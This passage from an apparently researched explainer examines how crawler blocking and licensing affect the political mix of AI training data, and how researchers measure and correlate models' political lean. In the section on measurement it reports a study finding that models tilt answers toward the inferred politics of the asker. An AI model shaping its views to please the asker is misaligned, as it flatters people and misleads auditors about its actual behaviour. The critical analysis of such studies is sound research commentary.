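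| | Hyperpartisan left | 18.9% | 22.4% | +18.6% |
| Audience score | Hyperpartisan, both sides | 27.7% | 31.0% | +12.1% |

Both ratings show a rise in hyperpartisan text, and the editors' ratings show a larger rise on the right than on the left. The percentages are hard to interpret, though, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not say what they divided by. According to the editors' ratings, hyperpartisan outlets on the left and right together supply 47.2 percent of the 2025 tokens. This is probably a share of the tokens from rated outlets. It cannot plausibly be a share of all FineWeb, since most web text comes from sites that nobody has rated.

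The figure for high-factuality outlets must then have a different denominator. More than half of the domains that Zhou and colleagues studied have high or very high factuality ratings, and these outlets could hardly supply only one in 400 of the tokens from rated sources. The same row of the table also has a smaller problem, because it reports a relative decrease of 41.3 percent, but a fall from 0.46 to 0.26 percent is a decrease of about 43 percent, and rounding does not explain the difference.

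The growth figures also differ within the paper. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results section gives a 12.1 percent rise for hyperpartisan domains under the audience scores. Their discussion section reports that, between the periods before and after 2023, hyperpartisan domains grew by 54.6 percent on the left and 43.5 percent on the right, while balanced domains shrank by 11.3 percent. If these three groups make up all the text, the hyperpartisan share before 2023 must have been between 17 and 21 percent, well below the 27.7 percent reported for 2020. Both sets of figures could be correct if other crawls before 2023 contained much less hyperpartisan text than the 2020 one, or if the second set counts something other than tokens. The 12.1 percent figure is safer to cite because its starting and ending shares are known.

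Blocking alone could produce an increase of that size. Removing 18.5 percent of the balanced text and about 7 percent of the hyperpartisan text from the 2020 mix would raise the hyperpartisan share from 27.7 to 30.4 percent, close to the 31.0 percent observed. But at these rates, blocking could not raise either side's share by more than about 14 percent in relative terms. Increases of 43.5 and 54.6 percent would need another cause, unless the sites that block hold far more text than the average site. They may well, since popular sites block more often.

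Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say they are not inferring causation. Comparing two releases five years apart cannot separate the effect of blocking from the arrival of new partisan sites or changes in what Common Crawl chose to copy. A stronger test would measure how the amount of text from each domain changed after it blocked CCBot, and compare that change with the trend at similar sites that never blocked it.

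Studies of robots.txt also miss other barriers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers about a fifth of the web, started blocking AI crawlers unless a site's owner allows them, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). This default could narrow the differences between outlets, because Cloudflare now blocks crawlers even for owners who do nothing.

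### The alarm about conservative training data

In February 2026, two organisations with a stake in Democratic politics warned that blocking was pushing training data to the right. PSG Consulting, owned by Page Gardner, a campaign consultant known for her work on women voters, published the research with her project Innovating for the Public Good. Dewey Square Group, a Washington public affairs firm founded by Democratic strategists, carried out the analysis. PSG Consulting reports the results and calls for regulation of AI companies in *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026).

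A study of 153 American news and political outlets, grouped by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, tested which of 27 AI crawlers could access each site. Centre-left sites were less than 40 percent accessible, while far-right sites were nearly 80 percent accessible. Sites with very low factuality ratings were about 90 percent accessible, compared with less than 50 percent for those with high ratings. Centre-left sites blocked a crawler by name in about 32 percent of cases, roughly eight times the rate for conservative sites.

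PSG Consulting also reports that the median centre-left outlet blocks all seven of the most important crawlers, while the median conservative outlet blocks none. These medians exaggerate the difference because outlets tend to block either everything or nothing, so the accessibility figures describe the gap better. For example, if 15 of 29 outlets block all seven crawlers and 14 block none, the median outlet blocks all seven. If one of the 15 stops blocking them, the median falls to zero.

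The study's finding that right-leaning outlets seldom block AI crawlers matches Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's, but does not independently confirm it, because both rely on the same organisation's ratings. The study also covers only 153 outlets, divided among several categories, so the choice of outlets could affect the result considerably.

The study measured which sites crawlers could enter, not how much text from each site a corpus contains. It therefore doesn't establish that models train disproportionately on right-leaning sources, although Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, an article by a leader of the media advocacy group Free Press, cites it as showing this. In RefinedWeb, left-leaning outlets supplied about 6.1 documents for every one from a right-leaning outlet. If blocking removed 60 percent of the left-leaning text and 20 percent of the right-leaning text,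 the ratio would fall to about three to one. The corpus would have moved far to the right but would still contain much more text from left-leaning outlets. Blocking by the largest left-leaning newspapers could remove more text than this calculation assumes, but the study provides no token counts to check this.

### The alarm about left-leaning licences

The Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in journalism, reached the opposite conclusion by counting contracts. In August 2025, its president wrote to two federal agencies, asking one whether the contracts violated President Trump's executive order on ideological neutrality in AI and the other to investigate them as unfair competition. NewsBusters, the Center's own news site, describes the evidence in *MRC Warns Trump Admin* (2025).

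The Center listed 97 agreements between media organisations and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and looked up each organisation's AllSides rating. AllSides had rated only 39 of the organisations. The Center reports that 59 percent of these were left-leaning and 5 percent right-leaning, but its description of the method gives 21 on the left, 14 in the centre and two on the right, which adds up to 37. If 23 were on the left, both the 59 percent and the total of 39 would be correct. The Center also attributes "at least 21" left-leaning outlets to OpenAI alone, so it may have used OpenAI's figure in place of the total for all five companies.

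OpenAI's agreements therefore include at least 21 left-leaning outlets and two right-leaning ones, Fox News and the *New York Post*. The imbalance is large even with the arithmetic corrected. However, the percentages do not cover the 58 agreements with organisations that AllSides had not rated, such as the book publisher HarperCollins.

The count also depends on what qualifies as one agreement. Romero (2025), in *The OpenAI-American Media Merger Is Now Complete*, lists six titles under OpenAI's single contract with News Corp, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and the *Australian*. PSG Consulting counted about a dozen major licensing agreements covering more than 50 publications. Neither count measures how much text publishers supplied, because a small magazine and a national newspaper with a century of archives each add one to the total.

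AI companies may have chosen publishers for their size and reputation rather than their politics, since AllSides places many large, established publishers on the left. Semafor's *AI companies freeze out partisan media*, written shortly after the News Corp deal, describes the sellers as ranging from centre-left to centre-right. It names Breitbart and the Daily Caller among the right-wing outlets without deals. To test fairly whether AI companies have a political preference, researchers would need to compare publishers of similar size and reputation that offered their archives, but refused offers are rarely public.

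The Media Research Center has continued its campaign with MRC Free Speech America's *OpenAI Helping Elitist Media Infiltrate Local News* (2026), which objects to OpenAI's alliance with Axios, an outlet AllSides rates Lean Left. Some of OpenAI's partnerships give newsrooms money or technology, so its partners are not necessarily sources of training data. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes a partnership that gives newspapers such as the *Seattle Times* grants, engineering help and AI credits.

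### How both alarms can come from the same newspapers

A newspaper that plans to sell its archive has good reason to stop crawlers from taking it for free. In a hypothetical case, the right-leaning *Prairie Ledger* leaves its 50,000 online articles open to every crawler, while the left-leaning *Harbor Courier* blocks all crawlers and licenses an archive of 500,000 articles to one AI company. Researchers who looked only at robots.txt files would see that only the *Ledger* is accessible and expect a shift to the right, but they would expect a shift to the left if they counted only licences. The licensed company could train on ten times as many articles from the *Courier* as from the *Ledger*, while its competitors would have only the *Ledger* and older copies of *Courier* articles.

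Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other crawlers. Two closed corpora may therefore contain quite different news, and an open corpus built from Common Crawl may resemble neither. PSG Consulting acknowledges that licences can restore blocked centre-left text, but argues that they do not correct the imbalance, because conservative text often enters through both open crawling and licences.

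Outsiders cannot check this argument. A licence may give a company current articles, archives that were never on the open web, or both. It may also be for a use other than training. Foundation Inc, a marketing firm, describes OpenAI's contracts as permitting training, display in ChatGPT's search results, or both. It quotes a January 2025 statement in which OpenAI mentions only summaries, excerpts and links in search. An article that ChatGPT retrieves can affect its answer even if the model was not trained on it.

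Even when a contract allows training, the public does not know how many of the articles remain after the company filters its data or how many times the model is trained on them. A company can increase the influence of a small, trusted source by repeating it during training. To measure how licensing affects a corpus's political mix, researchers would need token counts for each publisher, including repetitions, with licensed and crawled text listed separately.

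## How a model's political lean is measured

To find out whether the news outlets in a model's training text affect its answers, researchers have to measure the model's political lean as well as count the outlets. Most have used questionnaires written for people, which can give misleading results when a language model answers them.

### The political compass test

The political compass test is an online questionnaire from 2001 with 62 statements on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex. One statement is "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents answer each with strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

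The website does not publish its weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues worked them out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear formula to the resulting scores. They found that 18 statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score and one affects neither. Because fewer statements affect the economic score, each one counts for more. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement, and the social score by 0.47 for a social one. If a model answered at random, its economic score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points across attempts.

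Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used the test to measure how further pretraining on partisan text affected two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. These models cannot reliably pick an option from a list, so the researchers needed other ways to get an answer.

RoBERTa was trained to fill in hidden words, so Feng and colleagues gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and took the ten most probable words for the blank. They added up the probabilities of words on a positive list, such as "agree" and "endorse", and did the same for a negative list. They counted the answer as agreement if the positive total was larger and as disagreement if the negative total was larger. They then rescaled the two totals to add up to 1 and counted the answer as strong if the gap was more than 0.3. Suppose "agree" has a probability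 of 0.50, "disagree" has 0.25, and no other listed word is in the top ten. The rescaled totals are 0.67 and 0.33, so the answer is "strongly agree".

Many words on the lists, such as "support" and "oppose", do not fit grammatically before "with", so the result probably depends mostly on "agree" and "disagree". A model might prefer "agree" after almost any statement because "I agree with" is a common phrase. The test would still place that model on the compass, because it scores agreement as a political view.

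GPT-2 continues text, so Feng and colleagues gave it each statement followed by "Your response:" and collected ten free-form replies. They then used a stance detector, a second model that classifies a reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the statement. They discarded replies for which the detector's confidence was below 0.9 and averaged the scores of the rest.

Three annotators checked 110 replies from language models and found a clear stance in 80. The detector classified about 97 percent of those 80 correctly. One of the 30 unclear replies came from GPT-2, which responded to the claim that a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit by writing "The social responsibility of a company is not always of its own making." The confidence cut-off should remove many such replies, but it probably removes many clear ones too, because the detector's average confidence for clear replies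 was only 0.90.

### Statements from voting advice websites

Voting advice applications are websites that ask people about policy proposals and show them which parties gave similar answers. For *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues collected 239 statements from these websites in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. Parties had answered the same statements, so the researchers could compare a model's answers with theirs without deciding for themselves which answers were left-wing.

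Ceron and colleagues wrote each statement in six ways: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They also used six instructions, each with the answer labels in two orders, which makes 12 prompts. Because a model's answers are partly random, they collected 30 for each combination they tested. Their later study of training data used all the combinations, giving 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement.

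The 2024 study used the variations to remove unreliable answers. It counted a statement only if the model clearly favoured one side (in about 22 of 30 samples), kept its position when the wording or label order changed, and reversed it when the meaning was reversed. Negation was particularly difficult. On a scale where −1 means the answer always flips, six students scored −0.69 and Llama 2 70B, the largest open model tested, scored −0.36, although it was about as consistent as the students on paraphrases.

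The later study instead averages the answers. The stance of model *m* on policy *p* is

(1 / *n*) Σ *aⱼrⱼ*

where *n* is the number of statements about the policy that the model answered. For each statement *j*, *aⱼ* is +1 if agreeing with it supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. The model's response, *rⱼ*, runs from −1 (always disagrees) to +1 (always agrees).

Suppose three statements concern a larger welfare state. After the answers to the negated and opposite versions are reversed, 1,620 of the 2,160 answers favour free childcare and 540 oppose it, so the response is (1,620 − 540) / 2,160 = 0.5. The table adds two more invented results.

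| Statement | *aⱼ* | *rⱼ* | *aⱼrⱼ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare should be free | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The state should cut unemployment benefits | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| The state should pay for dental care | +1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The stance is (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.2, which is weak support. A stance of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have answered every statement inconsistently, or it may have firmly supported half of the proposals and firmly opposed the rest.

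Averaging also doesn't fully remove the effect of a model's tendency to agree. Four of the six wordings keep the original meaning and two reverse it, so a model that agreed with everything would average (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33, on every statement. This tendency can look like a political lean, because in the 2024 study left-leaning and centrist parties tended to agree with the statements and right-leaning parties to disagree. The researchers therefore analysed agreements and disagreements separately, and the models still matched left-leaning parties best in both.

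Scores for separate policies can show combinations of positions that a single left-right score would hide. In the 2024 study, the larger models' answers favored a bigger welfare state and environmental protection, but also law-and-order policies usually associated with the right.

### Changing the wording changes the answer

The main objection to these questionnaires is that models give different answers when researchers change how they ask. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given the political compass test to language models. Ten of them used prompts that pushed the model to choose one of the four options.

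Röttger and colleagues gave ten chat models the answer options without forcing them to choose one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 presented arguments for both sides. If a model normally discusses both sides, its forced choice may be weak evidence of how it treats the subject in ordinary use.

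They then tested Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 with ten nearly identical versions of the opening question. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. The largest differences between wordings exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter with all ten wordings, so the direction of their lean was much more stable than its size.

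Finally, they asked the two models to write freely, for example in a blog post, while taking a clear position. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither switched in the other direction on any statement. This suggests that the multiple-choice format itself encourages agreement. Even in free writing, small changes to the prompt still reversed some answers.

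This criticism applies only partly to Feng and colleagues, who had GPT-2 generate free-text answers. Their method still depends on the prompt, although they tried seven prompts and several paraphrasing tools and found the results moderately stable.

Defenders of the test say its results agree with those of other questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on different tests, but treats its own results only as positions on the compass. Such agreement is limited support, because the questionnaires may share the same problems. Another response is to average over many ways of asking, as Debevc and colleagues did by sampling 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other features for each setup. Most of their eight models still leaned left-libertarian on average, but the smallest were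 near the centre, possibly because their answers barely depended on the content of the statements.

A model's measured lean also depends on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That share fell to 14 to 43 percent when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85 to 93 percent when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat.

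Introductions that only named a conservative or progressive research institute produced the same pattern more weakly. This suggests that the models were adapting to the asker, though they might also have treated the earlier introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative. A standard test score therefore reflects both the model's usual lean and its prediction of what the asker wants to hear.

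### Measuring lean in ordinary writing

Newer tests use prompts that resemble everyday requests. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, from which they extracted 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues. Combining every request with a neutral, a positive and a negative form of each issue gives 2,490,576 prompts. Their experiments used 1,000 of the 3,916 requests.

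A language model classified each response on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, with a separate label for refusals. It often confused neighbouring points on the scale but almost never mistook support for opposition. Each of the eight models had a consistent position on more than 70 percent of the issues, meaning that at least half of its responses to the neutral prompts took the same position. That position was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a consistent position on 180 issues, but it was favourable or unfavourable on only 111 of them.

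A consistent position on an issue does not by itself place a model on the left or right, so Röttger and colleagues compared the models' positions with votes on 20 issues from iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. The models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones on 17 of the 20, though these volunteers and issues may not represent American politics as a whole. Being closer to Democrats also does not mean sharing their views. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, for example, while the models consistently opposed it.

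In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) used 36,000 writing prompts in English and Chinese on 60 issues taken from American and Chinese news outlets. They found that the prompt's language and the model's country of origin both affected the results. *PoliticsBench* (2026) instead uses 20 role-playing scenarios, each with four stages and open-ended answers.

### Why base models are hard to question

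These newer tests work best with models that follow instructions, but researchers studying training data also need to test base models. Because a base model only continues text, it may follow a survey question with another question or a list of unrelated options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the larger base models often spread their answers almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. The 2024 voting-advice study left base models out of its results because they gave no reliable answers. In the later study, Ceron and colleagues rewrote the prompts as text to continue, but still got weak signals from the base models.

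It is hard to tell whether post-training changed a model's lean when many of the model's answers don't reflect the statement it was given. Suppose a base model and its post-trained version both support a policy at 0.6 when their answers reflect the statement, and otherwise answer at random, averaging 0. If 30 percent of the base model's answers reflect the statement, its expected stance is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If 90 percent of the post-trained model's answers do, its expected stance is 0.54. Post-training seems to have tripled the model's support for the policy, but it only made the answers reflect the statement more often.

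Researchers can show the model someone's earlier answers to the same questionnaire before asking the next question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that this concentrates the model's predictions on "yes" and "no" and keeps them fairly stable across paraphrases. However, the earlier answers also give the model a political pattern to continue, so the test may miss a lean that the model shows without them.

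### What a change in score can show

If a model's score changes after further pretraining, its answers to the questionnaire have changed under the prompts used. Any further training might have caused this, so to attribute the change to partisan news, researchers need to compare the model with a copy trained in the same way on a similar amount of neutral news.

The change also has to be larger than chance would explain. Training on partisan news moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points in Feng and colleagues' experiments, much less than the 2.5-point change in GPT-3.5 from rewording. The smaller change can still be meaningful. If researchers test ten wordings before and after training, and the score rises by 0.4 to 0.8 points with each, the choice of wording cannot explain the rise. With only one wording, they could not tell whether the result held for others. They should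 also repeat the training with different random seeds, because two runs on the same text can produce slightly different models.

Researchers can also test the model on reversed statements. If training on right-wing news makes a model agree more often with both a statement and its negation, the training has changed the model's tendency to agree rather than its politics.

Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting any claim to the setting that researchers tested. If training on certain news repeatedly shifts a model's score on the Political Compass Test, that supports the claim that the news changed the model's answers to the test's 62 statements. To claim that the news would also slant articles the model writes about taxes, researchers would have to collect such articles and measure their stance.

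## Classifying the documents and comparing them with the models

Most of the political text in a training corpus comes from sites that nobody has rated, so researchers have to classify individual documents to measure the text's lean. They can then check whether a model takes the same positions as its training text. Ceron and colleagues did both for four pretraining corpora and two Olmo 3 post-training datasets.

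### Sorting documents into left, neutral and right

Classifying 100,000 documents took about 24 hours on one high-end processor, so Ceron and colleagues worked with random samples. They used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through a corpus. The program starts with the first *N* documents as its sample. It then adds each later document, number *k* in the corpus, with probability *N*/*k*, replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. Every document in the corpus has the same chance of being in the final sample.

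Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then separately labelled each document as left, right or neutral. The prompt instructed them to look for partisan terms such as "death tax" or "corporate welfare", agreement with either American party's positions, and one-sided coverage. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the document got the left or right label. If one chose left and the other right, the document got Gemma's label. This method favours left and right labels over neutral, because a document is neutral only if both models label it neutral.

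| Dataset | Use in training | Left documents per right document | Left share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | Main pretraining of Olmo 3 | 1.77 | 64% |
| Dolmino3 | Later, more selective pretraining of Olmo 3 | 1.66 | 62% |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of other models | 2.27 | 69% |
| The Pile | Pretraining of the Pythia models | 2.55 | 72% |
| Fine-tuning data | Example conversations for Olmo 3 | 6.28 | 86% |
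| Preference data | Pairs of answers for Olmo 3 | 4.46 | 82% |

Earlier versions of the paper gave ranges of 3 to 12 and 2.3 to 12 left documents per right one. They used other classifiers and the training data of the older Olmo 2, so the current version's lower ratios don't show that training data has become more balanced. The current counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile are identical to those in an earlier version that used a different classifier. Two classifiers are unlikely to produce exactly the same counts, so these two ratios may come from the older classifier. If so, they aren't strictly comparable with the other four.

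The classifier labeled roughly 4 percent of Dolma3 documents left, 2 percent right and 94 percent neutral, so the ratios leave out most of the text. To find out what the neutral documents contained, Ceron and colleagues took 5,000 from each dataset, 30,000 in total, and grouped them by vocabulary. The largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. A group on government and elections held 658 documents.

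### How classifier errors affect the ratio

When Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on human-labelled news articles, it found 59 percent of the left ones and 75 percent of the right ones. If it missed documents at the same rates in Dolma3 and made no other mistakes, the true ratio of left to right documents would be 1.77 × 0.75 / 0.59, or about 2.25, and the corpus would be less balanced than the measured ratio suggests.

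The classifier also makes the opposite mistake, labelling 14 percent of the neutral news articles as left or right. Its rate of such errors must be lower on Dolma3 as a whole, since it gave only about 6 percent of all those documents a lean. That is plausible, because a page of Python code contains less that could be mistaken for political lean than a news report on a tax vote does. Even so, if the classifier wrongly gave a lean to just 1 percent of Dolma3 documents, those would be about a sixth of all the documents it labelled left or right.

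Let *l* and *r* be the numbers of documents labelled left and right, and let *u* and *v* be the neutral documents among them. Ignoring confusion between left and right, the corrected ratio is

[(*l* − *u*) / 0.59] / [(*r* − *v*) / 0.75]

Suppose a sample of 100,000 Dolma3 documents contains 3,834 labelled left and 2,166 labelled right. Suppose also that 5,000 of the neutral documents deal with public affairs, and that the classifier labels 14 percent of them, or 700, as left or right. If all 700 are labelled left, the corrected ratio of left to right is 1.8. If all are labelled right, it is 3.3. With 10,000 such neutral documents, the range widens to between 1.4 and 6.4. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every case, but the ratio is quite uncertain.

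A second test can't narrow this range because it included no neutral documents that the classifier could mislabel as left or right. Annotators read 200 documents from the pretraining data and recorded each document's positions on eight policies. Ceron and colleagues kept only the documents whose positions were all on the left or all on the right. They chose the prompt from 14 candidates by its accuracy on the same news articles that they used for the main test, so the accuracy figures may be slightly too high.

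Reading a few hundred randomly chosen documents labelled left or right would show directly how many of the labels are wrong, both on news and on the blogs and forum posts that make up much of a corpus.

### News outlets and blogs

In an earlier version of the paper, Ceron and colleagues looked at the 25 largest source domains for left documents and the 25 largest for right documents in Olmo 2's pretraining data. The table gives the percentage of documents that came from news outlets and blogs.

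| Corpus | Lean | News outlets | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Left | 11% | 12% |
| Dolma | Right | 7% | 17% |
| Dolmino | Left | 14% | 7% |
| Dolmino | Right | 1% | 21% |

The *Guardian* and HuffPost were the main news sources of left-leaning text. *National Review*, the *Telegraph* and the *Spectator* supplied some of the right-leaning documents in Dolma, but fewer than the online forum Free Republic and the opinion site Townhall. The right-leaning text in Dolmino was almost entirely blog posts, along with material from the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, two fundamentalist Christian resources. Training on this text would expose a model to left-leaning views more often in professionally edited articles and to right-leaning views more often in personal or religious writing. That might affect how well the model can argue each side, although the study didn't test this.

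News accounts for an estimated 13 percent of the surplus of left documents over right ones in Dolma and 20 percent in Dolmino. The Dolma sample had 12,790 left documents and 4,644 right ones, a ratio of 2.75. News made up 11 percent of the left documents and 7 percent of the right ones, so removing it lowers the ratio only to 2.64. In Dolmino, removing news lowers the ratio from 3.12 to 2.71.

The true shares are probably higher, because a list of 25 domains leaves out smaller outlets. In Dolma3, documents from 94 outlets could account for at most about half of the surplus, and only if every document shared its outlet's lean.

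### Comparing text and models on eight policies

A single left or right label can't show whether a model and its training text agree about taxes or immigration. Ceron and colleagues therefore asked a language model whether each document discussed any of eight policies and whether it supported or opposed them. A corpus's stance on a policy is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of documents that support the policy and *O* the number that oppose it. The current version of the paper misdefines *S* through a slip, but an earlier version has it right. The score runs from −1 to +1 and ignores neutral documents. The stances in the table are calculated from the published counts.

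| Policy | Supporters' side | RefinedWeb documents for | RefinedWeb documents against | RefinedWeb stance | Pile stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | Left | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Environmental protection | Left | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | Left | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
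| Law and order | Right | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Free-market economic policy | Right | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| Spending restraint | Right | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

Both corpora lean left on all eight policies, but only barely on migration. Some of these differences may reflect labelling errors. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the two language models tested for this task, had an average precision of 0.77 on the 200 hand-labelled documents, so on average about a quarter of its labels were wrong. Its precision was lowest for law and order, at 0.69. The test set is also small, with only eight opposing documents for one policy.

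Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances by their responses to statements from voting advice websites. The Pearson correlation between the corpus stances and the model stances averaged 0.88 across pairs of a model and a dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship.

### Why a correlation of 0.88 proves little about the source

Each correlation uses only eight points, one per policy. The usual way to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval is to convert *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1 / √(*n* − 3), find the interval for *z*, and convert its limits back to *r*. With *r* = 0.88 and *n* = 8, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A single correlation of this size would be good evidence that some relationship exists, but weak evidence that it is nearly perfect.

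The mix of policies also makes a high correlation easy to get. Four of the eight policies count as left-wing and the other four as right-wing. A model that supported every left-wing policy at +1 and opposed every right-wing one at −1 would have stances that correlate at 0.91 with those of RefinedWeb. A corpus and a model can therefore match closely just because both lean left overall.

A stricter test would reverse the signs of the four right-wing policies, so that a positive number always meant left, and then calculate the correlation. This would show whether a model leans furthest left on the same policies as its training text. In RefinedWeb, those would be environmental protection and civil rights, while the text would lean least left on migration. An earlier version of the paper contains one such mismatch: the base version of Olmo 2 supported an open foreign policy, although Ceron and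 colleagues found no distinct stance on it in the model's pretraining data.

Even a match on individual policies might not show which corpus a model was trained on, because the corpora have similar stances. The average correlation between the stances of two pretraining corpora is 0.96, and for RefinedWeb and the Pile it is 0.997. If a model has a correlation of 0.88 with its training corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of 0.96 with a second, the model's correlation with the second can be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.98, and so could be higher than with its training corpus.

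The same problem affects attempts to identify which stage of training sets a model's political positions. In the Olmo 2 analysis, the correlation was 0.88 between the base model and its main pretraining corpus, and 0.93 between a post-trained model and its preference data. Ceron and colleagues took this small rise as a sign that pretraining had already set the positions. But by the published counts, RefinedWeb's stances correlate at about 0.91 with those of Olmo 2's fine-tuning data and 0.97 with those of its preference data. With datasets this similar, the correlations would be high at every stage, whichever stage the positions came from. A correlation also doesn't measure the strength of a stance, so it would stay the same if post-training doubled the model's score on every policy.

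Base models' inconsistent answers add further uncertainty. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study that could not measure base models' political bias with surveys.

Nobody in this study changed the training text to see whether the models' answers changed. A better observational test would use the policies on which the corpora differ. The Pile and RefinedWeb each differ significantly from both Dolma3 and Dolmino3 in the strength of their stance on open foreign policy and free-market economics. If the text matters, Pythia and Olmo 3 should differ in the same direction as their corpora on those two policies. The models also differ in other ways, such as size and age, so this result would not prove that the text caused the difference.

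### Comparisons using C4 and Supreme Court cases

*From Data to Model in Bias* then compared its results for 15 topics in C4 with models' responses. Language models rated the text from several political viewpoints. OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a vendor's summary of the study, gives four of these viewpoints' ratings of an editorial on tax reform. On the left-right scale, where positive means right, the scores ran from −0.2 for a left-wing opponent of tax increases to 0.6 for both right-wing viewpoints. A single model's label would not have shown that the right-wing opponent rated the editorial as strongly against tax increases while the right-wing supporter rated it as favouring them.

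The study used equivalence tests to decide whether a topic was balanced. An ordinary significance test might find no lean only because there is too little data. An equivalence test sets a small range around zero and checks whether the data rule out an average above the range and an average below it. A topic counts as balanced only if the data rule out both.

OwnYourAI reports that 73 percent of the topics (11 of 15) leaned left. It also gives the correlation between C4's stances and those of two small models as 0.560 for Llama-3.2-3B (*p* = 0.030) and 0.403 for Gemma-3-4B (*p* = 0.137). These numbers are second-hand. If they are correct, the method described above gives 95 percent intervals of 0.07 to 0.83 for Llama and −0.14 to 0.76 for Gemma, so the Gemma result is compatible with no correlation.

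Llama took the same side as C4 on 86.7 percent of the topics, and Gemma did on 80 percent. But C4 supported the position in question on 12 of the 15 topics, so a model that supported everything would have matched it on 80 percent. The developers have not fully disclosed the models' training data, so a match with C4 may reflect other web text.

*From Data to Model in Bias* also tested the effect of fine-tuning and concluded that bias in web text can pass into a model's answers. The comparison with neutral text matters here because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores, but politically rich datasets did not shift them differently from neutral ones.

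*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) considers another explanation, that models reflect public opinion. It uses 32 United States Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. According to Ceron and colleagues, the researchers searched pretraining corpora for documents containing terms related to each case, then compared the models' positions with the lean of those documents and with people's survey answers. The models' positions strongly reflected the documents but did not correlate strongly with the survey answers.

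Comparing models' answers with two possible sources is better than comparing them with one. The larger number of cases also helps, because a correlation of 0.88 across 32 independent cases would have a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.94. But a document about an abortion case might be a news report, a court opinion, a campaign leaflet or a blog post. The result therefore supports a link between models' answers and training text in general, and doesn't isolate the contribution of news.

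### Post-training and the share owed to news

Olmo 3's post-training data lean left more strongly than its pretraining data, so they are a second possible source of the finished model's politics. Ceron and colleagues found that the stance in the fine-tuning data is significantly stronger than in the combined pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, including civil rights and migration. The stance in the preference data is significantly stronger on three. Neither dataset has a significantly stronger stance on free-market economics or spending restraint.

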